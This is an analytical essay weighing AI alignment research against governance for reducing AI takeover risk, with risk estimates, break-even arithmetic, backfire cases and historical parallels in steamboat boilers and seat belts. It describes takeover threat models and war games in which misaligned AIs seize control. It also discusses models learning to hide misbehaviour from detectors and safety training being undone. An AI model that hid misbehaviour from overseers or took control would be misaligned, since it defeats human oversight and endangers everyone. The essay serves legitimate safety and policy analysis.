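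In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Spread over the years to 2100, the experts' figure is about four times the yearly risk allowed for a single dam, according to Globaia, even though a dam failure would be only a local disaster.

None of these answers is conditional on what people do. A respondent who says 3 per cent may be counting on good laws, on good research or on AI turning out to be easy to control, and the survey results don't show which. Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than the experts have, so their low figure deserves some extra doubt.

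### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives separate odds of AI takeover for five situations. The situations differ in how much political will there is, and so in how much time developers can spend on safety.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI Futures Project, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work; takeover risk 7% | The US and China slow down and check on each other; risk of catastrophe about 15% |
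| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time | The US slows a little and also holds China back, by anything from export controls to sabotage |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | The US slows by a few months and stays ahead of China |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power | Companies race at full speed |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort; takeover risk 75% | – |
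| S | – | Countries shut AI development down |

Greenblatt's risk estimate is more than ten times higher in the worst case than in the best, although the alignment problem is the same in each. Greater political will lowers the estimate by up to 68 percentage points. That reduction depends on both governance and technical work, because the ten years in his Plan A are useful because people spend them on safety research.

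He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work, and stresses the importance of the people who work at AI companies and lead them. His published risk estimates for Plans A and E help to explain this. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A removes 0.68 points of risk. Plan A is four steps above Plan E, so moving that point up one step removes 0.17 points on average. Aiming straight for Plan A is the better use of effort only if it is less than four times as hard as moving the world up one step. Since a treaty between rivals is much harder to get than a cautious team inside one company, it's easy to see why Greenblatt doesn't think Plan A meets that condition.

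His conclusion favours technical work that leads up to handing safety research over to AI systems. In Plan C, a company uses a few months to prepare for this handover, which he expects to be "janky". In Plan D, the small team tries to get as much useful research as possible out of the AI before a handover that is plausibly safe. Both plans depend on managers granting time and chips, which OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get. For Plan E, he thinks the first job is to increase political will.

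### The odds of a slowdown

The AI Futures Project recommends something close to Greenblatt's Plan A. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The two governments would ban rapid, automated AI research, make companies publish what happens in their training data centres, and let other countries and companies catch up. They would also build new data centres so that a rival could destroy them without a war if the deal collapsed.

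The group recommends Plan A but puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from late July 2026. Even if the plan happens, Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He says the most likely way for it to fail is that a national regulator wrongly approves a dangerous system, probably early on. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps over something unrelated such as a war over Taiwan, and the race resumes.

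Past agreements suggest that the second risk is serious. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It also reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a country using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to build a dangerous system. The alignment research done during a slowdown therefore has to be completed within a decade or two.

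Kokotajlo thinks several parts of the plan are unlikely, including any major deal with China, any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could, and especially the publication of all research. But he doesn't trust Washington insiders who call such things impossible, because he thinks they know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed politics.

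The group has also played about 100 war games, in which people take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. About ten assumed that the American and Chinese governments had already agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in one of them, the players limited computing power without opening up the research and made little progress on alignment for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

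These games are useful for finding ways a plan can fail, but they are poor evidence of its odds of success. The ten or so good games assumed the agreement, so they can't show how likely one is. The person playing the AIs decided whether they were aligned, so the games also can't show how often a slowdown would produce aligned systems.

The estimate has changed once in public. In a Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host said that after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut the chance of a race at full speed from 30 to 20. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. By then, 1,000 company employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. Plan A gained only three of the ten points taken from the race, so the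 remaining seven must have gone to other outcomes, such as less ambitious plans or a shutdown.

A deal might also come too late. In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, partly because talks with China could still be going on when the breakthrough came.

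Some critics think Plan A would barely help. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement gave a 98 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct, or at least lose any real control over the future, if the research community kept advancing much as it usually does. The reader thought inspecting data centres wasn't enough, because researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and preferred to restrict what they may share. A member of the Lightcone staff who had worked on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of computing power, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

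### A break-even sum

These estimates make it possible to ask how much research would have to achieve to match a small gain in the odds of a slowdown. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose that a slowdown has a 10 per cent chance of happening, that the risk of takeover is 15 per cent if it happens, and that it is 60 per cent if it doesn't. The total risk is

$$0.10 \times 15 + 0.90 \times 60 = 55.5 \text{ per cent.}$$

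Raising the chance of a slowdown from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the total risk by 0.45 points, to 55.05 per cent. To match that, research that helped only when there was no slowdown (90 per cent of cases) would have to cut the risk in those cases by 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or half a point, from 60 to 59.5 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a slowdown, *S* the risk with one and *N* the risk without, the cut that research must make to match one extra point is

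$$\frac{0.01 \times (N - S)}{1 - p}$$

| Case | Chance of slowdown | Risk with it | Risk without | Removed by one more point of chance | Research must cut the other cases by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 15% | 60% | 0.45 points | 0.50 points |
| Slowdown less likely | 5% | 15% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slowdown more likely | 20% | 15% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Greenblatt's two extremes | 10% | 7% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
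| Alignment fairly easy | 10% | 15% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Slowdown barely helps | 10% | 95% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first three rows count against the argument for preferring technical work. Whether a slowdown has a 5 or a 20 per cent chance makes very little difference to the result, so even if policy will probably fail, that alone can't settle the matter. The gap between the risk with a slowdown and the risk without one matters far more. Someone like Garriga-Alonso, who expects companies to align their models as they go, will think that gap is small and should favour research. The reader who gave 98 per cent should also favour research, at least over Plan A, but would probably prefer a stricter ban to either.

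Kokotajlo's own estimates imply a large gap between the risk under Plan A and the risk otherwise. If he still puts the overall risk at 70 per cent, and if that figure describes the same kind of catastrophe as his 15 per cent risk under Plan A, then a 15 per cent chance of Plan A implies a risk of about 80 per cent without it. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would then reduce the overall risk by about 0.65 points.

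Good research would probably also be useful during a slowdown, so it would need to cut risk by only 0.45 points, rather than half a point, whether or not a slowdown happened. Even half a point is less than a hundredth of the remaining risk. A supporter of research could reasonably say that a new method for supervising strong models might do better than that, while no campaign has yet moved Beijing and Washington a point closer to a slowdown.

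The calculation counts only one kind of policy success, and counting others would also help the case for policy. Suppose the less ambitious plans carry a risk of 50 per cent, ten points lower than in a race, and that all seven of the remaining points of probability went to them in August. The shift after the attack on Hugging Face would then have removed about two points of risk, 1.35 from the extra chance of Plan A and 0.7 from the rest. But no advocate or donor caused the attack. It was also bad news about alignment, which Kokotajlo called "a bit worse" than he had expected. If the same news raised the risk by 2.5 points in every case except Plan A, the gain would disappear.

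### Why the numbers are weak

Very few people have made estimates of this kind, and the estimates aren't independent of each other. Greenblatt's percentages are one person's judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated its own plan's odds of success, and Alexander, who wrote favourably about the plan, had contributed some of its text. Their range of 5 to 20 per cent reflects the uncertainty, but the true figure could easily lie outside it.

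The forecasters also all expect a small number of companies to reach superintelligence soon, mostly in a race between the United States and China, and think it will probably go badly if nobody slows down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo had criticised his group for reinforcing the idea of a race, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. He thought Ngo might be right. If Erdil is right that full automation is more likely to come around 2040, governments would have much longer to reach an agreement, which would change both the odds of a slowdown and the risk without one.

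None of these estimates has been checked against an outcome, because nobody has seen an AI takeover or a verified slowdown. Todd, by contrast, could compare forecasts of AI progress with what happened. The gap between Greenblatt's 7 per cent and Kokotajlo's 15 per cent for broadly similar plans may reflect different definitions, different views of alignment, or just the difficulty of choosing a number.

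The calculation also leaves out the cost of each extra percentage point. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project estimates the first equipment for verifying a deal would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Those are the costs of carrying out an agreement that two governments already want. A donor choosing between governance and alignment research would need to know the cost of persuading the governments to seek an agreement, and the cost of the research that would cut the risk by half a percentage point if they never do.

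## How each kind of work can make things worse

A research project or lobbying campaign that fails wastes its funders' money and time, but one that backfires can do much greater harm to everyone else. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by two. It will probably succeed, but on average it raises the risk by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). A project with a 10 per cent chance of cutting the risk by three points, and no chance of raising it, lowers the risk by 0.3 points on average. Any claim that alignment research is the surer bet therefore has to account for how much harm it could do as well as how likely it is to succeed.

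### Research that speeds up AI

The main dispute about harm concerns training on human feedback, the most widely used alignment method. The method made language models easier to sell, and sales attract investment, which may bring dangerous systems closer.

Christiano, who led the 2017 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that someone else would eventually have used human feedback. He guessed that his work on RLHF and on early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

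Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. He compared its effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

The two came closer to agreement when they compared that sum with total AI investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated that general AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's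 impact, so by his estimate the method brought general AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

Whether training with human feedback made things worse depends largely on how good ChatGPT would have been without it. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained on example answers and its successor, trained with human feedback. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which he called "economically unviable" compared with ChatGPT. He believed that Microsoft had released Sydney without human feedback training, but he was relying on another user's guess.

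Neither Christiano nor Habryka measured anything, and Christiano was judging his own work. He also thinks most useful safety work will happen on systems much closer to being dangerous. If he is right, losing a few weeks in 2023 matters less than losing a few weeks just before a takeover becomes possible. Even the loss Habryka estimates is modest for a method that every leading developer now uses.

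Christiano also lists benefits. Researchers have to get a basic method working before they can study how it fails, and more ambitious methods such as debate use the same ingredients. A commenter in the same discussion objected that if companies would have developed human feedback anyway, the alignment researchers achieved nothing by doing it, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, has real effects, and that people have to weigh the good ones against the bad. That is a fair reply, but the more certain supporters of research are that companies would soon have found the method without them, the less credit they can take for the best result in the field.

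### The disputed line between alignment and capabilities

A funder might try to avoid this harm by paying only for alignment research and not for capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that the two can't be separated that way. Research often has effects that researchers didn't foresee. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, ended up with laws for objects on Earth. Human feedback made models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. AI critics that catch a model's errors can also clean up the data used to train the next one. Google DeepMind's debate experiment made the judge harder to fool and the model better at mathematics.

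Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about what the danger is. Ngo notes that people who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Alignment is also hard to define separately from capabilities. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program whose programmers want it to win. A version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions.

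Ngo would replace the line with a spectrum that combines two questions. One is whether the research targets a model's average behaviour or its worst, such as rare misbehaviour when it predicts nobody will notice. The other is whether the research only tries to make something work or tries to understand how the model works inside. Making models bigger is at the capabilities end, MIRI's kind of theory is at the alignment end, and human feedback and scalable oversight fall in between.

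This is useful for choosing projects, though Ngo admits the placements are subjective. It also suggests that a funder can reduce but not eliminate the risk of speeding up AI.

### Safety scores that give false assurance

Alignment research can also do harm if it makes a system look safer than it is, because the developer may then release it sooner or watch it less closely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested one way this could happen. If scores on safety tests rise whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

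Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and combined each one's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, and the researchers counted anything under 40 per cent as low.

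Two common tests of alignment with human preferences had far higher correlations with ability. The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades answers to 80 conversation questions, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models. Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The two alignment tests also correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training as they did with ability.

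This shows that companies could mislead people in this way, but not that any company released a model early because of it. Some research does improve safety without raising general ability, and Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety tests publish each test's correlation with general ability so that buyers and regulators can tell the difference. In the best recent example, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it. But a test can prevent a release only if it detects the problem. Training a model against a misbehaviour detector may teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping, and the developer would then have more confidence in a more dangerous model.

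### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

An AI that reliably does what people want also does it for people with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this puts alignment research in a dilemma. A misaligned AI that is better than people at all intellectual work might take control for itself, while an aligned one might help a small group take control or help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. They point out that a would-be dictator couldn't get an AI to follow a plan with many steps unless it was at least partly aligned.

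They think the dilemma may be escapable. Whether an aligned system endangers people depends partly on whom it is aligned with, which in principle could be everyone. It also depends on how the system responds when its owner's goals change. A system that keeps its original goals is harder to misuse than one that adopts whatever its owner wants next. Safety researchers want the second kind partly because developers can correct its mistakes more easily, but the same feature would let a thief or a dictator give it new orders.

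Some researchers think current alignment techniques make misuse easier, though how much depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can type to it can try to persuade it to break its rules. Someone who can train it further can use human feedback to replace its goals, and even a little extra training can undo its safety training. People who can download the whole model can do all of this, and nobody can stop them. Anthropic researchers made a similar admission when they introduced training against written principles, writing that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

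So far there is evidence of actual harm only on a small scale. Users regularly get models to break their rules. On catastrophic misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two early studies in which people planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. They also cite company reports from 2025 that newer models were becoming more useful for such tasks. They call their conclusion speculative and admit that they looked at only a few techniques.

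Supporters of alignment research have two good replies to the concern that it could increase misuse. The first is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a very capable system with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack, should also reduce misuse and has no obvious way of causing it. The second reply is that misuse by people is a different danger from AI takeover, but this helps only someone who cares solely about takeover. Anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes in general has to subtract the added risk of misuse from the benefit of alignment.

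Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think governance mostly avoids this trade-off. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who pays for damage should reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. They take this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to favour such measures over narrowly technical ones. They make exceptions, including large government grants for alignment research, which would have the same trade-off. But they mainly consider whether rules that work as intended would have bad side effects. Most worries about policy concern rules that turn out differently than intended, or how people react to them.

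### Rules that favour big companies or drive work elsewhere

A large company can bear the fixed cost of a rule more easily than a small one. A commenter on Christiano's post predicted that Microsoft and Google might even welcome regulation that slowed everyone down while hampering their smaller rivals. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, made a related complaint about differing state laws at a panel in December 2026. He said they could be especially costly for smaller businesses and might lead some services to leave a state.

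The effect is probably small for frontier AI. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, as the failed Utah bill would have done. Green-Lowe argues that a company that can spend $1 billion on training a model can also spend $1 million on an audit. He accepts that companies can capture a regulator, and his organisation's model bill would have required the agency to publish every exception it granted.

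He also warns against seeing capture everywhere. When the US government shut down the low-cost Chinatown buses in 2012, a critic blamed lobbying by larger carriers such as Greyhound, but officials had found that the buses had fatal accidents at seven times the normal rate.

Entrenchment could reduce the risk of takeover, since fewer developers would be easier to watch. But it would also give a few companies more power, which makes catastrophic misuse more likely.

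A second worry is that strict rules will push development to countries with weaker ones. Green-Lowe quotes Amodei calling AI companies' threats to leave the United States "just theater". Technology companies have stayed in Silicon Valley and Manhattan despite high rents and taxes, and their researchers might refuse to move. California's law hasn't driven out OpenAI or Anthropic.

Computing power moves more easily than people do, so a country that limited training at home could see some of it continue abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers who couldn't buy restricted American chips rented time on them in overseas data centres, until the Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. A strict national rule can also fail without anyone moving, if foreign rivals catch up. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company could do so in six months, which is a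 reason to want a treaty and also the strongest argument against halting alone. Neither problem is serious for a law that only requires an audit or an incident report.

### Political backlash

If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may reject it for that reason. Green-Lowe takes this risk seriously, especially for advocates from places like Berkeley, where 90 per cent of voters chose Kamala Harris. He thinks an average of four hours' training per person would solve most of the problem. He says advocates should stop comparing AI to global warming and Covid, and should insist on sponsors from both parties.

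The evidence from 2026 on whether AI policy is becoming partisan is mixed. A Republican White House killed a Republican's bill in Utah, so that split was within the party. In November, two Democrats and a Republican became the leaders of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members. But Lau and colleagues write that after the Democrats' victory, Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Four hours of training can improve how advocates talk, but it can't do much about a party that takes up the issue because it has just won an election.

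A backlash can also produce laws that block later rules. State laws give the industry a reason to ask Congress for a single national standard, and a weak one can stop states from passing anything stronger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group said a proposal by Trahan and Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter that month against a three-year freeze in a House draft, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state laws. Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, told Keith's panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

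By the end of November 2026, these efforts had produced an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute. It's also hard to blame safety advocates for them, because state AI bills cover many subjects and the industry would have wanted a national standard even without SB 53 or its vetoed predecessor.

Some critics think that campaigning too early hardens the opposition, and that a defeat in California persuades politicians elsewhere that the case for safety laws is weak. Green-Lowe answers that opponents appear whenever a serious bill does. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and most of them would have had jobs without any AI safety movement. Bills take months to pass, so advocates couldn't have passed one before opponents noticed. His argument is persuasive about opposition from industry, but less so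 about undecided politicians, who may well draw conclusions from a failed bill.

### A pause that ends in a faster race

Only the most ambitious policies, such as a ban on large training runs, can backfire in the most serious way. If companies keep buying chips during a ban, they can use all of them at once when it ends. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. After a two-year pause, developers would have four times as many chips as when it began, and they could make progress in a few months that would otherwise have taken years. Safety researchers and regulators would have less time to react to each new model.

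Christiano used the same reasoning against holding back alignment methods to slow AI down. He thought the slower progress would later give way to faster, more abrupt change, which would cancel most of the benefit.

No government has tried such a pause, and the company pauses of 2026 covered only part of the work at two developers, so there is no direct evidence. In an AI Futures Project war game, misaligned AIs took over after a new administration lifted the limits. This shows how the failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

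One main reply is that a pause can also limit chip production, so that few chips accumulate. The other is that even if developers do move faster afterwards, researchers will have had extra time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on how well researchers can work without stronger models to study, which is also a problem for MIRI's draft treaty.

### Green-Lowe's case that the best policies are clearly positive

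Green-Lowe thinks worries like these have made people far too hesitant. The policies he calls best are modest. They would require a company's chief executive to get a second opinion, from someone such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimates that even a strict set of rules for frontier developers would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion.

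He weighs this against the value of a small reduction in risk. If a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. He also thinks a law is worth having even if it becomes obsolete, because it protects people in the meantime.

The arithmetic refutes the objection that such rules cost too much, but the rules could still backfire. By the same arithmetic, a law that raised the chance of those billion deaths by 0.1 per cent, for example by blocking a better law, would do $1 trillion of harm. Green-Lowe therefore has to rely on his separate answers on oligopoly, relocation and partisanship. Those answers are good for a rule that requires a second opinion, but they don't cover a halt to development, which would cost far more and could end in a race.

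Christiano, writing about his own side, similarly says that research on human feedback isn't automatically good and that each project needs an argument that it addresses a real failure.

### The two sets of harms compared

The entries here are rough judgements.

| Harm | How likely | How large | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | | |
| Speeds up AI | Has probably happened | Days to about four months in the best-known case | Poorly, since nobody sees the slower alternative | Not at all once others know the method |
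| False assurance | Plausible; the opportunity exists | Very large for a superhuman system | Poorly, until something fails | Only if someone notices in time |
| Models learn to hide misbehaviour | Plausible | Very large | Hardly at all | Possible if someone notices |
| Helps bad actors | Certain on a small scale, uncertain for catastrophes | Up to very large | Clearly, but often after the harm | Not for models anyone can download |
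| **Policy** | | | | |
| Entrenches large firms | Unlikely with high thresholds | Small for takeover, larger for concentration of power | Clearly | Slowly |
| Moves development elsewhere | Unlikely for mild rules, likely for a strict national halt | Small to large | Fairly clearly | Partly |
| Makes safety partisan | Partly under way | Years of delay | Clearly | Over several elections |
| Provokes blocking laws | Often attempted, not yet enacted by Congress | Large on short timelines | Clearly | By repeal |
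| Faster race after a pause | Likely if chips keep accumulating | Very large | Clearly, if inspectors can count chips | Hardly at all |

The harms from policy are generally easier to see, so opponents and advocates can correct them. Less than four months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, for example, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Nobody can withdraw a training method in the same way. The permanence of research findings, which supporters of research cite as an advantage, applies equally to harmful findings.

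Reversing a political mistake takes time, though. On Erdil's longer timeline, a three-year freeze on state laws would be a nuisance, but on Kokotajlo's it could last until after AI companies had automated their own research. A shorter timeline therefore makes political mistakes harder to undo in time, and so more like technical ones. Speeding up AI by a few weeks also does more harm on a shorter timeline, because those weeks are a larger share of the time left.

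In both technical alignment and governance, the work least likely to backfire is also unlikely to be enough. Theory like MIRI's does little to speed up product development, but no developer has adopted it. An audit requirement is unlikely to cause a race, but it won't stop a determined company from building a system that the auditors can't understand. The efforts that could do the most good, such as an automated alignment researcher or an international halt, could also do the most damage if they went wrong.

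## Technical fixes and regulation in the history of dangerous technologies

People argued over whether to rely on engineers or lawmakers long before they worried about AI. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966), a physicist who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that governments could often get round a social problem with a "technological fix". Solving such a problem directly means persuading many people to act against their short-term interests, whereas a technical project needs far fewer decisions. His example was the Manhattan Project, which was comparatively simple to organise once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He also borrowed the campaigner Ralph Nader's point that building safer cars would cut road deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

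Some of Alvin Weinberg's forecasts were far too hopeful. He expected huge nuclear plants to be desalinating seawater on dry coasts around the world within 10 to 20 years, which never happened on that scale. But he claimed less for technology than people remember. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, describes him as hinting that engineers might eventually replace social scientists, and perhaps even policymakers, but Weinberg's 1966 article ends by agreeing with his critics that this will never happen, that fixes tend to create new problems, and that putting one into effect takes social action. He thought technology could "buy time" for slower social change, whereas MIRI wants policy to buy time for research.

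Weinberg's main reason for preferring technical fixes, that it is hard to change the habits of millions of people, also applies poorly to AI. A law on frontier AI would only have to change the behavior of a few companies, though these companies can afford a lot of lobbyists.

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say when technical fixes work. They contrasted vaccines, which have been a great success, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no clearly better method. Arizona State University's summary, *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), gives their conditions:

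1. The technology itself contains most of what connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system.
2. People can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists, instead of searching for the basic theory.

Alignment work on current products does reasonably well by these rules. Companies keep improving one standard kind of training, and users can tell whether a model follows instructions. Work on superhuman systems fails the second condition, because people couldn't check the output, and nobody knows yet whether it meets the first. For problems like that, Sarewitz and Nelson say research should be presented as a long-term search for basic knowledge with a significant chance of failure, not advertised as likely to succeed soon. That undercuts the claim that alignment research is a sure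 bet, but the rules don't show that regulation would do any better.

### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816. Over the next three decades 185 boats blew up on the western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. One estimate puts the deaths between 1816 and 1848 at about 3,270.

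In 1817, a panel in Philadelphia recommended that steamboats carry two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that owners test boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. Engineers also misunderstood why boilers burst. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but didn't understand the reason.

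In 1830, after an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people, the Treasury secretary agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. The grant, estimated at about $1,500, was the first the federal government made for private research. Over nearly seven years, the Institute's researchers tested metals and valves, and burst boilers on purpose in an abandoned quarry. They disproved the theory that hydrogen caused boiler explosions and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

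Congress did nothing until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. In July it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Crew members whose negligence killed someone now faced up to ten years' hard labour, and an explosion became evidence of the owner's negligence. But few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Inspectors had to say whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the act required no test, and their only income was the $5 that owners paid them for each inspection. The auditors whom AI companies are hiring under the White House accord could have a similar conflict of interest.

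The law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 was much stronger. It required inspectors to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. It also limited that pressure and made owners keep the boilers supplied with water when the boat was stopped. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had suggested 35 years earlier. A new federal service employed the inspectors and issued licenses to engineers and pilots.

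On the western rivers, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, the average number of explosions per 100 million person-miles fell by about three-quarters, from 0.87 in 1845–52 to 0.23 in 1853–60.

Their other finding favours technical fixes. The explosion rate had already more than halved between the 1830s and the late 1840s, with no effective law. Shortly before 1852, many owners had fitted glass water gauges and the "doctor", a separate pump that fed the boilers while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. Explosions per mile were 77 per cent below the projection in 1853, but only 42 per cent below it by 1860. If the projection is right, engineers would eventually have made the same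 improvement, and the law brought it forward by roughly a decade. The paper is an unpublished draft, and one of its tests contains a sign error, although correcting it doesn't change the result.

Langlois and colleagues suspect, but don't test, that government-funded research did more for safety than the rules did. The research was slow to reach people working on the rivers. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, though in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report containing long extracts. Explosions fell sharply only after the 1852 law, so the research may have mattered most by giving lawmakers something definite to require.

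The 1852 law didn't end the danger. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from prison camps. Congress strengthened the law again in 1871.

### Seat belts

American carmakers could fit seat belts long before federal law required them. Nash offered lap belts in 1949, and Ford made them an option on its 1956 models as part of a safety campaign. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry decided that safety didn't sell. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let other manufacturers use the patent freely.

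Road deaths kept rising, to nearly 51,000 in 1966. Nader had accused carmakers of neglecting safe design in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and General Motors had to apologise in the Senate for having him investigated. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. So a law made the safer car universal, although it was one of Weinberg's examples of a fix that avoids social engineering.

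Even then, most people didn't wear the belts. The government tried another technical fix and had carmakers build 1974 models that wouldn't start unless the front passengers were buckled up. Drivers hated this, and Congress banned the requirement the same year. In 1984 only about one driver in seven wore a belt. New York then became the first state to make people wear them. By 1987 more than half the states had followed, and belt use had roughly tripled.

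Economists have disputed how many lives the 1966 law and its successors saved. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the federal standards had not reduced total deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that laws requiring people to wear belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

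The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,500 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure includes everyone a device saved, whether or not the law required the device.

The long-term trend suggests both sides have a point. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures showing that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 6.0 in 1957, with no federal safety law. The rate then fell by only 8 per cent in the ten years to 1967, by 39 per cent in the next ten, and by another 21 per cent by 1987. The decade of the 39 per cent fall also included an oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, so the safety standards can't explain all of the improvement.

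### Ozone-depleting chemicals

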